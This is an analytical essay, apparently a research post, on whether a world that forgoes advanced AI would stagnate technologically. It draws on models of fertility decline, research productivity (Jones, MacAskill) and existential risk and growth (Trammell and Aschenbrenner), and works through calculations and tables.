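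Whether fertility recovers depends on why it fell, which economists have not settled. *Why Is Fertility So Low in High Income Countries* (Kearney and Levine, 2025) attributes the fall to "shifting priorities", meaning that parenthood has become less central to adult life as norms about work, gender and leisure have changed. *Humanity Is No Longer Replacing Itself, and No Market Will Fix It* (Fernández-Villaverde, 2026) attributes it to modern life making childlessness cheap and a third child expensive. According to The Freedom Frequency's summary of an interview with him, Fernández-Villaverde calls this explanation speculative and admits that the puzzle is unsolved. If either explanation is right, a rich society that stopped advancing would keep the conditions that lowered its fertility, and would probably go on shrinking.

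Geruso and Spears follow the UN's projection to 2100, then assume that every country converges to the same fertility rate. The first three columns of the table are theirs. The last two translate each fertility rate into the terms of Jones's equation. They assume 30 years between generations, replacement at 2.1, β = 3 and technology growing by 1 per cent a year when the decline begins.

| Births per woman in the long run | Where this was normal in 2023 | Births fall below 10 million a year | Population decline per year | Ceiling on technology |
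|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | South America | 2660 | 0.5% | 1.9 |
| 1.66 | United States | 2445 | 0.8% | 1.7 |
| 1.5 | Europe | 2345 | 1.1% | 1.5 |
| 1.2 | East Asia | 2280 | 1.9% | 1.4 |
| 1.0 | South Korea | 2270 | 2.5% | 1.3 |

Geruso and Spears chose ten million births a year, compared with around 140 million in 2022, as an arbitrary marker for a world in which a complex economy might be hard to sustain. That many births would sustain a population of very roughly a billion, if people live to about 85. If fertility worldwide matched the American rate, fewer than 30 billion people would be born from now on, compared with about 120 billion so far.

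They present depopulation as a risk, not a forecast, and do not expect the population to keep shrinking until only one couple is left. They cite a statistical projection by the demographers Raftery and Ševčíková that gives a 90 per cent chance of global fertility staying below replacement until 2300, and so a 10 per cent chance of a reversal. The true uncertainty may well be larger, because the fertility rates in such models come from a history with no reversals.

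Spears and Geruso brought the subject to a wider audience in their 2025 book *After the Spike*. The title refers to the graph of human population, which rises steeply and then falls just as steeply. They argue that people should want the population to stabilize, and that nobody yet knows how to make this happen. A stable population would be enough to remove Jones's ceiling.

### Whether high-fertility groups would reverse the decline

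Even when fertility averages 1.5 children per woman, some people have five or six. If their children also have large families, their descendants will make up a growing share of each generation, and their fertility will eventually become the average. Suppose that 1 per cent of humanity grows by 2 per cent a year while everyone else shrinks by 1 per cent. The total population would start rising again after about 130 years, and the fast-growing group would make up half the population two decades later.

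In *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely*, Collins and Page (2018) used this idea to criticize the UN's population model. The model assumes that fertility in countries that have completed the move to small families tends towards a long-run average. They replaced that assumption with one in which people partly inherit their fertility, and concluded that the world's population is unlikely to stabilize in the foreseeable future.

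In reply, Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022) argue in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth* that some transmission of high fertility from parents to children is not enough to keep a population growing. Many children of large families have small ones. A group keeps growing without converts only if the number of children per woman, multiplied by the share of those children who go on to live as their parents did, is more than about 2.1. A group averaging six children per woman grows even if 60 per cent of the children leave, but one averaging 2.5 can lose only about 16 per cent.

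High fertility has been moving towards the second case. Geruso and Spears, who worked on the reply, point out that high fertility in a group used to mean six children per woman and now often means 2.5. They divided women in India into 16 groups by education, region and religion. Fertility was falling in all 16 and was already below two in several.

The measured link between parents' and children's family sizes is also weak on average. *Cross-National Patterns of Intergenerational Continuities in Childbearing in Developed Countries* reports that people have about 4 per cent more children for each additional sibling. At that rate, someone from a family of six children would have about 17 per cent more children than someone from a family of two. If people from two-child families average 1.5 children, those from six-child families would average about 1.75, which is still below replacement.

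However, the link between parents' and children's fertility may be getting stronger. Vogl's *Intergenerational Associations and the Fertility Transition* used data from 40 developing countries and found that this link breaks down when fertility first starts to fall, then strengthens as the fall continues. The effect on average fertility is small so far. According to Geruso and Spears's summary of Vogl's results, differences in family size between groups raise the average by about 4 per cent where women have fewer than three children.

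One small community would be enough for a reversal, however, if it had many children and most of them stayed, so national averages are not the best test of the argument. Jones mentions the ultra-Orthodox in Israel, whose fertility was above seven children per woman in the decades before a study published in 2000. Geruso and Spears doubt that the social pressure that holds a small community together would still work on hundreds of millions of people living in many places and doing every kind of job. Their doubt is reasonable, but nobody has observed such a community grow that large.

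Arenberg and colleagues therefore show that a reversal is not inevitable, as their title claims, but they do not rule one out. Timing may matter more. Warren, whose simulation Geruso and Spears cite, found that a small high-fertility group would need about seven centuries to have a major effect on world population, and that the effect would probably still be modest in 2300. On Jones's equation, growth would have faded to almost nothing well before then. Heritable fertility is thus a better argument against permanent stagnation than against stagnation lasting several centuries.

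### More researchers from fewer people

Jones's ceiling depends on the number of researchers, which can grow even while the population shrinks. If the population shrinks by 0.5 per cent a year while the share of people doing research rises by 2 per cent a year, the number of researchers grows by about 1.5 per cent a year. At 2 per cent a year, the share would rise tenfold in a little over a century. Most countries could keep raising it for decades, especially those where few people now get the education that research requires.

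Urbanization might also delay the Empty Planet. Jones cites work showing that cities can keep growing while the total population falls, which would help if city dwellers produce more than their share of ideas.

All of this postpones and raises the ceiling, but by less than one might expect. Suppose the share of people in research rose tenfold overnight and stayed there while the population fell by 1 per cent a year. With β = 3, technology would level off at 3.1 times today's level instead of 1.59 times, so ten times as many researchers would only about double the ceiling. If the share took a century to rise tenfold, the ceiling would be lower than 3.1 because the population would shrink in the meantime.

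Better-trained researchers could make up for falling numbers indefinitely only if training kept improving without limit. Jones points out in a footnote that each generation starts from nothing and spends perhaps 16 years in education, so the same 16 years would have to make each generation more capable than the last. He notes that the data on education and earnings show no such pattern.

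## Whether progress could continue or restart without advanced AI

A shrinking number of researchers would halt technological progress, but the halt might not be permanent. In a chapter on stagnation in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the longtermist philosopher William MacAskill writes that he thinks a worldwide stagnation could last for centuries or even millennia. He also discusses what might end it, including advanced AI, biotechnology and a recovery in birth rates.

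### A stagnation with no outsiders

MacAskill's main historical example is the Islamic Golden Age, which began under the Abbasid Caliphate in Baghdad. Between the eighth and twelfth centuries, the largest libraries in Muslim societies held hundreds of thousands of books, while the largest in Western Europe held fewer than a thousand. According to What We Owe The Future's *End Notes*, scientific progress in the Islamic world slowed markedly sometime between 1200 and 1400, although some historians date the slowdown later or doubt that it was large. The share of books about science fell. In the eighteenth century, Ottoman presses printed about 50,000 copies of books, and European presses printed a billion.

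Song China is a similar case. By 1200 it had the world's richest economy, and its craftsmen were smelting iron with coal and printing with movable type, according to a review of Johan Norberg's book *Peak Human* that Econlib quotes. The Mongols conquered the Song almost a century before the Ming took power, so the review's explanation that the Ming dynasty ended this golden age by restricting movement and exchange is too simple.

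Norberg's general explanation, in an article for the IMF (2025), is that established elites regain power and strike back at newcomers, and that pessimism is self-fulfilling. MacAskill mentions a related hypothesis that an anti-scientific religious ideology spread in the Islamic world because it helped political elites entrench themselves.

None of these endings stopped progress worldwide, because other societies carried on. Europe took up and extended much of what Muslim scholars had learned. If the whole world stagnated, there would be no outsiders to continue the work. A single country could still restart growth, and MacAskill thinks one probably would if societies remained diverse. But he believes much of the world already shares a single culture, and that a culture hostile to science could persist for a long time, especially under a world government. Stagnation might also reinforce itself.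 In a passage quoted in Bella Caledonia's *Thinking of Tomorrow from Today* (2022), he argues that a stagnant world would have less economic reason to value critical thinking, and would favour hierarchy and conformity instead.

MacAskill is not entirely consistent about how uniform the world is. Schliesser (2022) points out in *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* that MacAskill's book also compares the present to the Hundred Schools of Thought, a period in ancient China when many philosophies competed. Schliesser adds that this was also the Warring States period, and that the absence of an empire helped keep the competition going.

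Forgoing advanced AI makes the lack of outsiders a more serious problem than it is in MacAskill's account. A global ban has to bind every country that could build the technology, so by design it leaves no outsider to restart growth with AI. The ban would not stop anyone from restarting growth by other means unless the institutions enforcing it also suppressed other research.

### How likely stagnation is, and how long it would last

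In an endnote, MacAskill gives four probabilities for the rest of this century: 35 per cent that growth slows "towards stagnation", 30 per cent that it speeds up, perhaps because of AI, 25 per cent that it continues at 2 to 4 per cent a year, and 10 per cent that a catastrophe kills billions. He warns that these numbers are extremely uncertain. The 35 per cent includes futures in which growth only slows, so it is not his probability that progress stops.

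The forecaster Eli Lifland thinks 35 per cent is far too high. In *My take on What We Owe the Future* (2022), he gives stagnation a 5 per cent chance. Five forecasters, including Lifland, gave estimates from 1 to 10 per cent, and their combined estimate was also 5 per cent. Most of the disagreement is about when advanced AI will arrive. Lifland put the probability of AI transforming the economy by 2100 at 80 per cent, and he reads MacAskill's figures as implying about 33 per cent.

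The relevant number for a world that gives up advanced AI is the chance of stagnation if no such AI arrives. Lifland calculates that MacAskill's figures imply about 52 per cent, and his own estimate is 25 per cent. On this measure they differ by a factor of two instead of seven. However, neither was estimating the effects of a ban. Some of the worlds they considered lack advanced AI because it proved too hard to build, and the politics of those worlds might be quite different from the politics of a world that had agreed not to build it.

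MacAskill argues that the expected length of a stagnation is over 1,000 years even for someone who thinks it would probably be short. If there is a 90 per cent chance that it lasts 200 years and a 10 per cent chance that it lasts 10,000, the average is 0.9 × 200 + 0.1 × 10,000 = 1,180 years, of which 1,000 come from the less likely case. Lifland estimates 600 years, with less than a 2 per cent chance of 10,000 years or more. He doubts that the world would stay uniform for millennia, particularly without the technology to enforce uniformity.

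Neither estimate amounts to permanent stagnation. In the endnotes to What We Owe The Future, MacAskill says that without advanced AI, cultures would keep changing over many thousands of years, and one of them would eventually restart growth. He sees the main danger as what might happen in the meantime, including getting stuck with technology that the world cannot sustain.

### More researchers and better institutions

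MacAskill compares a world with a shrinking population to one that relies on Switzerland for all new technology. Even with excellent institutions and a large share of people in research, he says, it would have too few researchers to make much progress. Schliesser objects that neither MacAskill nor Jones really considers educating most of humanity to Swiss standards. He suspects they leave this out because it counts as a one-off gain in their models.

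Research effort would grow a lot if people in all countries could contribute. MacAskill estimates that it has grown at least 500-fold since 1800, with very roughly a factor of 15 from the number of people in countries that can contribute and a factor of 30 from the share of them who do research. He counts 3.6 billion people in such countries today, meaning countries of at least upper-middle income. Including all 8 billion or so people in the world would a little more than double that number. The potential gain is probably larger, since many of the 3.6 billion live in countries that do much less research per person than the leading ones.

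Raising the share of output spent on research and development again would be harder where it is already high. The United States officially spent 3.1 per cent in 2019. A survey that MacAskill cites suggests such figures capture only 55 per cent of what firms spend on innovation, which would put the true share nearer 6 per cent. At that level, another thirtyfold rise would be impossible, and a tenfold rise would take more than half of the economy.

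Jones's equation makes it possible to calculate what extra researchers would achieve. If their number is suddenly k times as large and then stays constant, the growth rate of technology after t years is

k·g / (1 + β·k·g·t)

When t is large, the 1 in the denominator hardly matters and k cancels out, so the growth rate is about 1/(β·t). With β = 3, technology grows by roughly 0.07 per cent a year after 500 years, whether there are as many researchers as today or a hundred times as many. The larger workforce will have produced much better technology by then, but it will also face much harder problems.

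The table applies the equation to several cases, with β = 3 and initial growth of 1 per cent a year. In the last two cases, the number of effective researchers rises steadily for a century and then stays constant.

| Effective researchers | Technology after 100 years | Technology after 1,000 years | Years until output per person grows only 0.1% a year | Output per person by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
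| Same as today | 1.6 | 3.1 | 470 | 4 times today's |
| Doubled at once | 1.9 | 3.9 | 480 | 5 times |
| Tenfold over a century | 2.3 | 6.6 | 560 | 12 times |
| A hundredfold over a century | 4.0 | 14 | 580 | 39 times |

Training researchers in countries that now have few could make people several times richer, but it would postpone stagnation by less than a century. These estimates are somewhat high because they ignore duplicated work. If the number of researchers then started to fall, technology would again approach a ceiling.

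Better scientific institutions have a similar effect. If funding agencies chose projects more wisely, or scientists spent less time applying for grants, each researcher would achieve more. But a reform that doubles what researchers achieve is equivalent to doubling their number, as in the second row of the table. MacAskill accepts this, and considers it very unlikely that such reforms could raise the growth rate for a thousand years. He gives the example of an increase from 1.5 to 2 per cent for a single century, which he thinks would already be enormously difficult. That would leave people about 63 per cent richer at the end of the century than they would otherwise have been.

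Schliesser objects to all such calculations because growth models leave a lot of uncertainty even over short periods, and small mistakes in them matter more over longer ones. He also sees no reason why the next leap in productivity should have the same causes as the Industrial Revolution. Lifland thinks MacAskill underrates new paradigms, which can open up fields where easy discoveries are plentiful again. But the measured fall in research productivity already includes the effects of the past century's new paradigms, so future ones would have to come more often or matter more.

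### Enhanced researchers

MacAskill suggests in the book that cloning scientists with the abilities of Einstein, or genetically engineering people to be better at research, could make up for a smaller population. Human cloning may be technically close. Mu-Ming Poo, one of the researchers who reported cloning macaque monkeys in 2018, said after that work that "technically, there is no barrier to human cloning". MacAskill expects laws and strong social norms to prevent human cloning, and thinks this may be for the best, because cloning could help a regime entrench bad values.

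Unlike education, genetic enhancement could build up over generations, because children would inherit the changes. But with β = 3, a constant number of researchers could keep technology growing by 1 per cent a year only if each became 3 per cent more effective every year, or about 2.4 times as effective every 30 years, for as long as growth continued. Nobody knows whether human biology allows even a few 2.4-fold increases. A single large improvement would have the same effect as adding researchers.

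Lifland thinks that some countries would try cloning or genetic enhancement if stagnation began to look likely, because whoever succeeded might become a world power. This argument is reasonable for ordinary international competition, but a world that had banned advanced AI everywhere would have shown that it could restrain such competition, and it might ban radical enhancement for similar reasons. Governments would also have to wait about 25 years for the first enhanced children to start doing research.

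Yudkowsky and Soares want a global ban on superintelligence, but according to Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), they also suggest creating a team of genetically engineered "supergeniuses" to help the world make the transition to superintelligence safely. Bostrom notes that they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after what he presumes would be a very long delay. Under their plan, the enhanced researchers would help end the ban, so they would not have to sustain progress without AI forever.

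### The AI that already exists

A world that gave up advanced AI could keep the systems of 2026, which already do some research. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026), OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts produced by one of its models. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warns that the other results could contain errors, and most of the manuscripts have not yet been independently checked. OpenAI had not released the model, so a ban that allowed only systems already in public use might exclude it. Mathematics also suits AI unusually well because it needs no laboratories or clinical trials.

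The evidence from software is less impressive. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, with no corresponding rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* Besides writing code, making software involves deciding what to build, testing it and persuading people to use it. The gap could narrow if firms get better at these other tasks as they reorganize around AI.

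Suppose existing AI made every researcher 30 per cent more productive, which is a guess based on those software releases. With a constant number of researchers and β = 3, technology would be about 9 per cent better in the long run than without AI. If researchers became 180 per cent more productive, it would be about 40 per cent better. Either gain would matter a great deal to people alive at the time, but neither would prevent stagnation.

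A ban could also let developers keep improving AI as a tool, as Sharpe proposes. To sustain growth of 1 per cent a year with a constant number of people, such tools would have to make researchers about 400 times as effective within two centuries. At some point, people would do so little of the work that the tools would in effect be advanced AI. A ban strict enough to prevent this would also keep the tools from sustaining growth indefinitely.

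### Lifting the ban

A later generation could also change its mind. If there were a 5 per cent chance every 30 years that people lifted the ban or that it broke down, the ban would last 600 years on average, with an 18 per cent chance of lasting 1,000 years and practically no chance of lasting 10,000. For a ban to have even odds of lasting 10,000 years, the chance of its ending in each generation would have to be about one in 480.

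Few political arrangements have been nearly that stable. The international refusal to clone people is sometimes offered as a precedent, but it has lasted only decades, and human cloning would give governments much less money and military power than advanced AI would. As growth slowed, breaking the ban would also become more attractive compared with what people could achieve without advanced AI.

The calculation assumes the chance stays the same from one generation to the next, and it might not. A prohibition could become a taboo that hardly anyone questioned, or the body enforcing it could grow powerful enough to suppress opposition. The usual lifespan of treaties is therefore not enough reason to dismiss MacAskill's estimate of a 10 per cent chance of a very long stagnation. Lifting the ban would also help only if the world could still build advanced AI.

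### Whether advanced AI would restart growth

The argument against forgoing advanced AI assumes that building it would keep progress going. Many economists doubt that automation would have that much effect, because the tasks that remain hard to automate would limit overall growth. Aghion, Jones and Jones make this argument in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019). Farmers in rich countries, for example, have become vastly more productive, but demand for food did not rise to match, so farming shrank as a share of the economy and growth came to depend on other sectors.

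The same thing can happen in research. If AI does a share p of the work instantly and at no cost, and people move to the rest, research proceeds 1/(1 − p) times as fast. Automating half of the work doubles the speed, and automating 90 per cent makes it ten times as fast, the equivalent of ten times as many researchers. AI that did 90 per cent of research would count as advanced AI, but under Jones's equation it would not postpone stagnation for long if automation stopped there. With β = 3 and a constant number of people, growth of 1 per cent a year requires the share of work left to people to halve about every 23 years.

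Some of the remaining limits on progress would be physical. The Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, took a quarter of a century from the start of planning in 1984 and cost nearly $5 billion in materials and labour. A biologist commenting on Schliesser's essay argues that an AI could have ideas within microseconds but would then have to wait for experiments to test them, and that the ideas would compete for limited funding.

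People who expect explosive growth reply that the bottleneck disappears if AI and robots can eventually do every task, including building laboratories and more robots. Suppose each machine produces A units of output a year, a share s of that output goes into new machines, and a fraction δ of the existing machines wears out. The number of machines then grows at the rate

s·A − δ

If the machines also do research, A rises and they multiply faster, so the number of researchers can grow faster and faster. To keep growth steady, that number needs to grow only β times as fast as technology, so growth accelerates even if ideas keep getting harder to find.

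*Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) reviews the objections to expecting explosive growth and concludes that most are unlikely to be decisive. It finds such growth plausible if AI can broadly replace human labour, but does not consider high confidence justified. The dispute depends mainly on whether any essential tasks would remain that machines could not do or speed up. If people insisted on human judges, or if safety trials still had to follow patients for ten years, some parts of the economy would stay slow. For the comparison with forgoing AI, however, it would be enough for AI to keep taking over the remaining work at a steady pace, even if growth were not explosive.

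Advanced AI could also make stagnation last longer. MacAskill thinks it could let a government or other group preserve its values indefinitely, since AI systems could keep pursuing the same goals long after the people who set them had died. If those values included hostility to research, the cultural change that would eventually restart growth in a world without AI might never come. He puts the chance of a lock-in this century above 10 per cent, but that estimate covers values of every kind, not only those opposed to progress. Schliesser finds the scenario far-fetched, because one version requires most of the great powers to agree on an institution and give it the means to defend itself. A single country with a decisive lead in AI might not need their agreement.

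Stagnation could therefore result from building advanced AI as well as from forgoing it. MacAskill thinks that speeding up AI development could reduce the risk of stagnation, but writes "I just don't know" about whether it would be good overall.

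## Whether a civilization that stopped advancing could survive

Some writers doubt that a civilization could survive centuries of stagnation, because a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could happen in that time. Aschenbrenner argues in *The Risks of Stagnation* that "it is stagnation that is risky and it is growth that leads to safety".

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee who now runs an investment fund, developed the argument with the economist Philip Trammell. In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), they object that economists who weigh growth against existential risk usually treat stagnation as perfectly safe. They write that it is safe "only if the current technology state poses no such risks", in a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter. The world already has nuclear weapons and the means to alter pathogens, and a society that stopped advancing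 would still face the risks from both.

### What a constant hazard does over time

The model starts from the hazard rate, the probability per year of an existential catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. Trammell and Aschenbrenner count only human extinction, or an equally complete and permanent loss of human welfare, as an existential catastrophe. They do not count a comfortable plateau, though Bostrom would.

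In the December 2024 version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, the hazard rate h depends at first only on the level of technology. Each level brings dangers, such as the ability to engineer pathogens, and protections, such as vaccines. The probability of surviving until year t is

S(t) = e^(−H(t))

where H(t) is the cumulative hazard, the sum of the hazards of all the years up to then. If technology stops advancing, h stays the same and H(t) is simply h·t. This grows without limit, so the probability of survival falls towards zero. A civilization that stays at one level of technology will therefore suffer a catastrophe sooner or later, however small the hazard. Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate this with a shock that returns the world to 1924. The hazard may have been much lower then, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again, and with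 enough repetitions one of them would presumably go wrong.

The expected time until the catastrophe is 1/h years, which can be very long.

| Hazard per year | Expected further years | Chance of lasting 100 years | 1,000 years | 10,000 years | 100,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 90% | 37% | 0.005% | practically none |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 1 in 870,000 | 870,000 | 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 89% |

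A civilization facing a constant annual risk of destruction has only a 37 per cent chance of lasting as long as its expected survival time, because a few very long survivals raise the average. If the risk is 0.1 per cent a year, its chance of surviving falls below 50 per cent after about 690 years.

The hazard of 0.1 per cent comes from the economist Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of climate change, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner adopt it for the present day. Stern assumed this figure, rather than measuring it, to decide how much weight to give future generations. The last row uses a 2019 estimate by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, based on the record of large natural disasters and the survival of other mammal species, that the natural hazard is below one in 870,000 a year. If nature were the only danger, humanity could expect to survive at least another 870,000 years.

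In 2019 Aschenbrenner, under the username leopold, presented an early draft of the model in a forum post, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*. Commenters discussed how dangerous today's technology would be if research stopped. One, called riceissa, started with Toby Ord's estimate of a roughly 19 per cent chance of a man-made existential catastrophe within a hundred years. After removing unaligned AI and unforeseen dangers and reducing the share for engineered pandemics, riceissa arrived at between 0.3 and 4 per cent a century. Trammell replied that most of Ord's estimate concerns inventions still to come. If the present hazard were 1 per cent a century, he said, most of it would probably come from sources such as existing nuclear stockpiles and an unstable climate, and ending research might lower it only to 0.8 per cent.

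Trammell's figure of 0.8 per cent a century falls inside riceissa's range of 0.3 to 4 per cent, so they disagreed less about how dangerous a plateau would be than about how much danger it would avoid. At 0.8 per cent a century, a civilization would last about 12,500 years on average. Across riceissa's range, the average would be between 2,500 and 33,000 years.

On any of these figures, civilization would be unlikely to last another 100,000 comfortable years, as in the longtermists' scenario. To have an even chance of lasting that long, it must face a total hazard of no more than about one in 144,000 a year. If natural disasters account for one in 870,000, the man-made hazard can be at most about one in 170,000, or about 1/170 of Stern's figure.

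The man-made hazard could be that low, because killing everyone is much harder than killing most people, and a disaster from which the survivors recover does not count toward it. MacAskill points out that a nuclear winter would affect some regions much less than others, and that people in places like Australia and New Zealand could probably survive and rebuild. A stagnant civilization might therefore collapse, perhaps more than once, long before it went extinct.

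### Whether growth leads to safety

A civilization has any chance of lasting forever only if its yearly hazard falls towards zero fast enough to keep the cumulative hazard finite. If the yearly hazard started at 0.1 per cent and halved every century, the cumulative hazard would never exceed 0.144, and the chance of surviving forever would be 87 per cent. Halving the yearly hazard once and leaving it there would only double the expected survival time.

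Trammell and Aschenbrenner give two reasons why growth might help. The first is that a society that advances faster spends less time at each dangerous level of technology. If a stretch of progress takes a century and the risk of catastrophe is 0.1 per cent a year, the total risk is almost 10 per cent. At twice the speed, the same progress takes 50 years and the total risk is about 5 per cent. This helps only if later technology is safer. If the annual risk never falls towards zero, a catastrophe is eventually certain at any speed.

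The second reason is that richer societies buy more safety. Works in Progress' *Securing posterity* gives the intuition: people sacrifice much more to prevent deaths than they did a hundred years ago, because they are richer and value life more relative to further goods. In the 2024 model, with the letters changed here to avoid confusion with earlier equations, the hazard is

h = c·Y^m·x^n

Y is the most that people could consume with the technology they have, and x is the fraction they do consume. They give up the rest for safety, either by spending it on things like pandemic detection or by banning dangerous ways of producing goods. The constants c, m and n are positive, and n is larger than m. A higher Y raises the hazard, so technology is dangerous in itself. But with m = 1 and n = 2, a society that doubles its output and puts the whole gain into safety halves its hazard.

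How much people choose to give up depends on γ, which measures how quickly additional consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. If it is 1.5, each doubling adds about 30 per cent less than the one before, while a longer life remains valuable. The best policy in the model lowers the hazard fast enough to give civilization some chance of surviving forever only if γ is above 1. Otherwise, a catastrophe is certain even under that policy.

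For γ above 1, the hazard first rises and then falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar pattern that economists have proposed for pollution. Poor societies accept risky technologies because they badly need the goods these produce. Once people have most of what they want, they begin to pay for protection.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner simulate this with γ = 1.5, growth of 2 per cent a year and a present hazard of 0.1 per cent. The hazard rises for about another 25 years, until people begin to sacrifice consumption for safety, and then declines. In the simulation, civilization has about a 65 per cent chance of surviving forever from today. A sudden ten-year leap in technology would raise that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points.

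A world that stopped advancing today would face more risk in the long run, because it would never become rich enough to start paying for safety. Its hazard would stay at 0.1 per cent a year, and after about 430 years its total risk would match the 35 per cent that the growing world faces over its entire future. But the stagnant world would be safer for roughly the first 300 years, because the growing world's yearly hazard climbs to almost 0.18 per cent before it falls, and the later fall takes a long time to offset the extra risk.

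The simulation also makes stagnation look somewhat worse than it needs to, because its planner spends nothing on existential safety today. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that this may be unappealing, and say that a small change to the formula would remove this feature without affecting the long run.

Slow growth might not be enough for survival either. If output per person rises in proportion to t^k, where t is time, survival requires k to be above 5 with the values used in the simulation. With a constant number of researchers, output per person would grow roughly as t^0.5 if ideas get harder to find as quickly as Bloom and colleagues estimate, and as t^1.5 if productivity rises in a straight line, as Philippon estimates. In this model, a stable population that never built advanced AI would therefore also suffer a catastrophe eventually, even though it kept advancing.

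That result depends heavily on numbers that nobody has measured. With n = 5 and γ = 3, for example, the threshold drops to about 0.9. Philippon's world would have a chance of surviving forever, but a world with the research productivity that Bloom and colleagues estimated would not.

### The risk of building advanced AI

Trammell and Aschenbrenner call the danger of having a technology state risk, because it builds up for as long as the world remains in a given state. For example, nuclear war could break out in any year in which nuclear arsenals exist. Transition risk is the risk people take once, when they develop something new. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn that may contain a black one, a technology that destroys whoever discovers it. In this comparison, the danger comes from drawing, so people who stop are safe.

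In the 2019 discussion, riceissa compared the two kinds of risk to getting wet. If rain is falling, running home keeps a person drier than walking. If the drops hang motionless in the air, a person hits just as many by running home as by walking, but stays dry by standing still.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that complete stagnation is the safest path when risk comes only from new inventions. The effect of the speed of progress is less clear. If each invention carries the same risk however many others people are working on, faster progress brings the same total risk sooner. If trying many things at once makes each of them more dangerous, faster progress raises the total. Faster progress can also lower the total when a safety measure, such as monitoring wastewater for new pathogens, covers many experiments with the same effort as one.

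The 2025 version considers both kinds of risk together. According to the passages 2PM quotes, the growth rate that minimizes total risk may be moderate, but it stays above zero as long as there is any state risk. Permanent stagnation is therefore not the safest policy in the model, though this leaves open which technologies should supply the growth.

Advanced AI would probably bring both transition risk and state risk. Losing control of the first systems more capable than people would be a transition risk, which a world that never builds them would avoid. Even if the first systems were safe, someone could misuse later ones in any year, so some state risk would remain. Advanced AI might also reduce other state risks by speeding up vaccine development or making treaties easier to verify.

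The main result about acceleration applies to speeding up all technology together, so it does not settle whether to build advanced AI. Forgoing advanced AI removes a single technology, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that holding back the right one can lower risk more than changing the speed of research as a whole. They also give an example in which safety measures improve on a fixed schedule while dangerous technology speeds up. If the technology gets far enough ahead, the chance of surviving forever can drop to zero. People who want to slow AI down often worry about a similar gap between what AI systems can do and how well anyone can control them.

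The 2024 version ends by recommending risk-reduction measures only if they are targeted and do little to slow broad technological progress. A ban on advanced AI is targeted, but its effect on progress depends on how much growth would continue without AI. If research would still carry on at a good pace, the ban would remove one danger and sacrifice only a modest amount of growth, but if advanced AI is the only way to keep research going, the ban would give up nearly all future growth.

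A simplified comparison shows how much the level of the hazard matters. Suppose that building advanced AI carries a single, immediate chance of catastrophe and, if all goes well, permanently removes every other danger. Forgoing AI then gives better odds of survival at first, but the cumulative risk on the plateau eventually exceeds the risk of building AI. The table shows how many years this takes.

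| Hazard per year on the plateau | If building AI has a 10% chance of catastrophe | If it has a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 105 | 690 |
| 0.01% | 1,050 | 6,900 |
| 1 in 870,000 | 92,000 | 600,000 |

The assumption that AI would remove every other danger strongly favors AI. If some danger remained, all of these times would be longer.

The same arithmetic applies to a temporary ban. At an annual hazard of 0.1 per cent, waiting 50 years carries about a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe. The wait improves the odds of survival if researchers use it to reduce the risk from AI by more than about 5 percentage points. At a hazard of 0.01 per cent, a reduction of half a point would be enough.

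Another participant in the 2019 discussion noted that the benefits of growth in the model take a long time to arrive, and would never arrive if AI caused a catastrophe within the next 50 to 100 years. The early draft modeled growth in general, and its curves covered many centuries.

### Fuels and pathogens

MacAskill argues in *What We Owe the Future* that a society might stop advancing at a level of technology it cannot sustain. If progress had ended in the 1920s, for instance, people would have depended on coal and oil, without solar panels or nuclear reactors to replace them. They would have used up the fuel, warmed the climate, and then lost the energy supply their industry relied on.

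Reliance on fossil fuels is less worrying for a world that stops advancing now, because people already know how to get electricity from sunlight, wind and uranium. Steel, cement, fertilizer and long-distance flight still rely mostly on fossil fuels, and the substitutes tend to cost more. But technology would keep improving for a while even if the number of researchers shrank, and some of that progress could help replace fossil fuels. A society that failed to replace them would more likely become poorer than die out.

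MacAskill's point about engineered pathogens is stronger. People know how to make some viruses more dangerous, and he fears that progress might stop before they know how to defend themselves against them. The hazard could then increase without any new inventions, as methods that only a few specialists have mastered today become routine in thousands of laboratories. The hazard rate in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's first model cannot rise this way because it changes only when technology does.

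But defences can spread too. Governments could stockpile protective equipment, monitor wastewater, improve building ventilation and restrict who can order synthetic DNA, all with existing technology. A stagnant society would have centuries to put these measures in place. It is uncertain whether they would stop a pathogen designed to evade them, and a society without new medical research would have trouble responding to one that got through.

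### Whether the danger would ever pass

The case for growth depends on what Carl Sagan called a "time of perils", a period in which humanity is powerful enough to destroy itself but has not yet become safe. The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that such a period is temporary. He argues that people who believe it is temporary have mostly asserted this without a strong defence, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner repeat his criticism in their introduction.

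Thorstad considered the Kuznets curve the best argument for a time of perils, according to *Summary: High risk, low reward*, a digest of his paper. But he objected that Aschenbrenner's early model made risk depend on consumption, while the most worrying risks plausibly come from technology itself. For example, consuming less does not make people safer from a pathogen that somebody already knows how to make.

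In a footnote, Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that their newer model is robust to this criticism. In that model, the hazard rises directly with technology, and safety spending can still reduce it. This answers the objection only if n is larger than m, so that a society can make itself safer by spending the gains from growth on safety. They admit that if this is never possible, a catastrophe is unavoidable unless consumption falls to zero. The model shows that a time of perils could be temporary, but it provides little evidence that the present one is.

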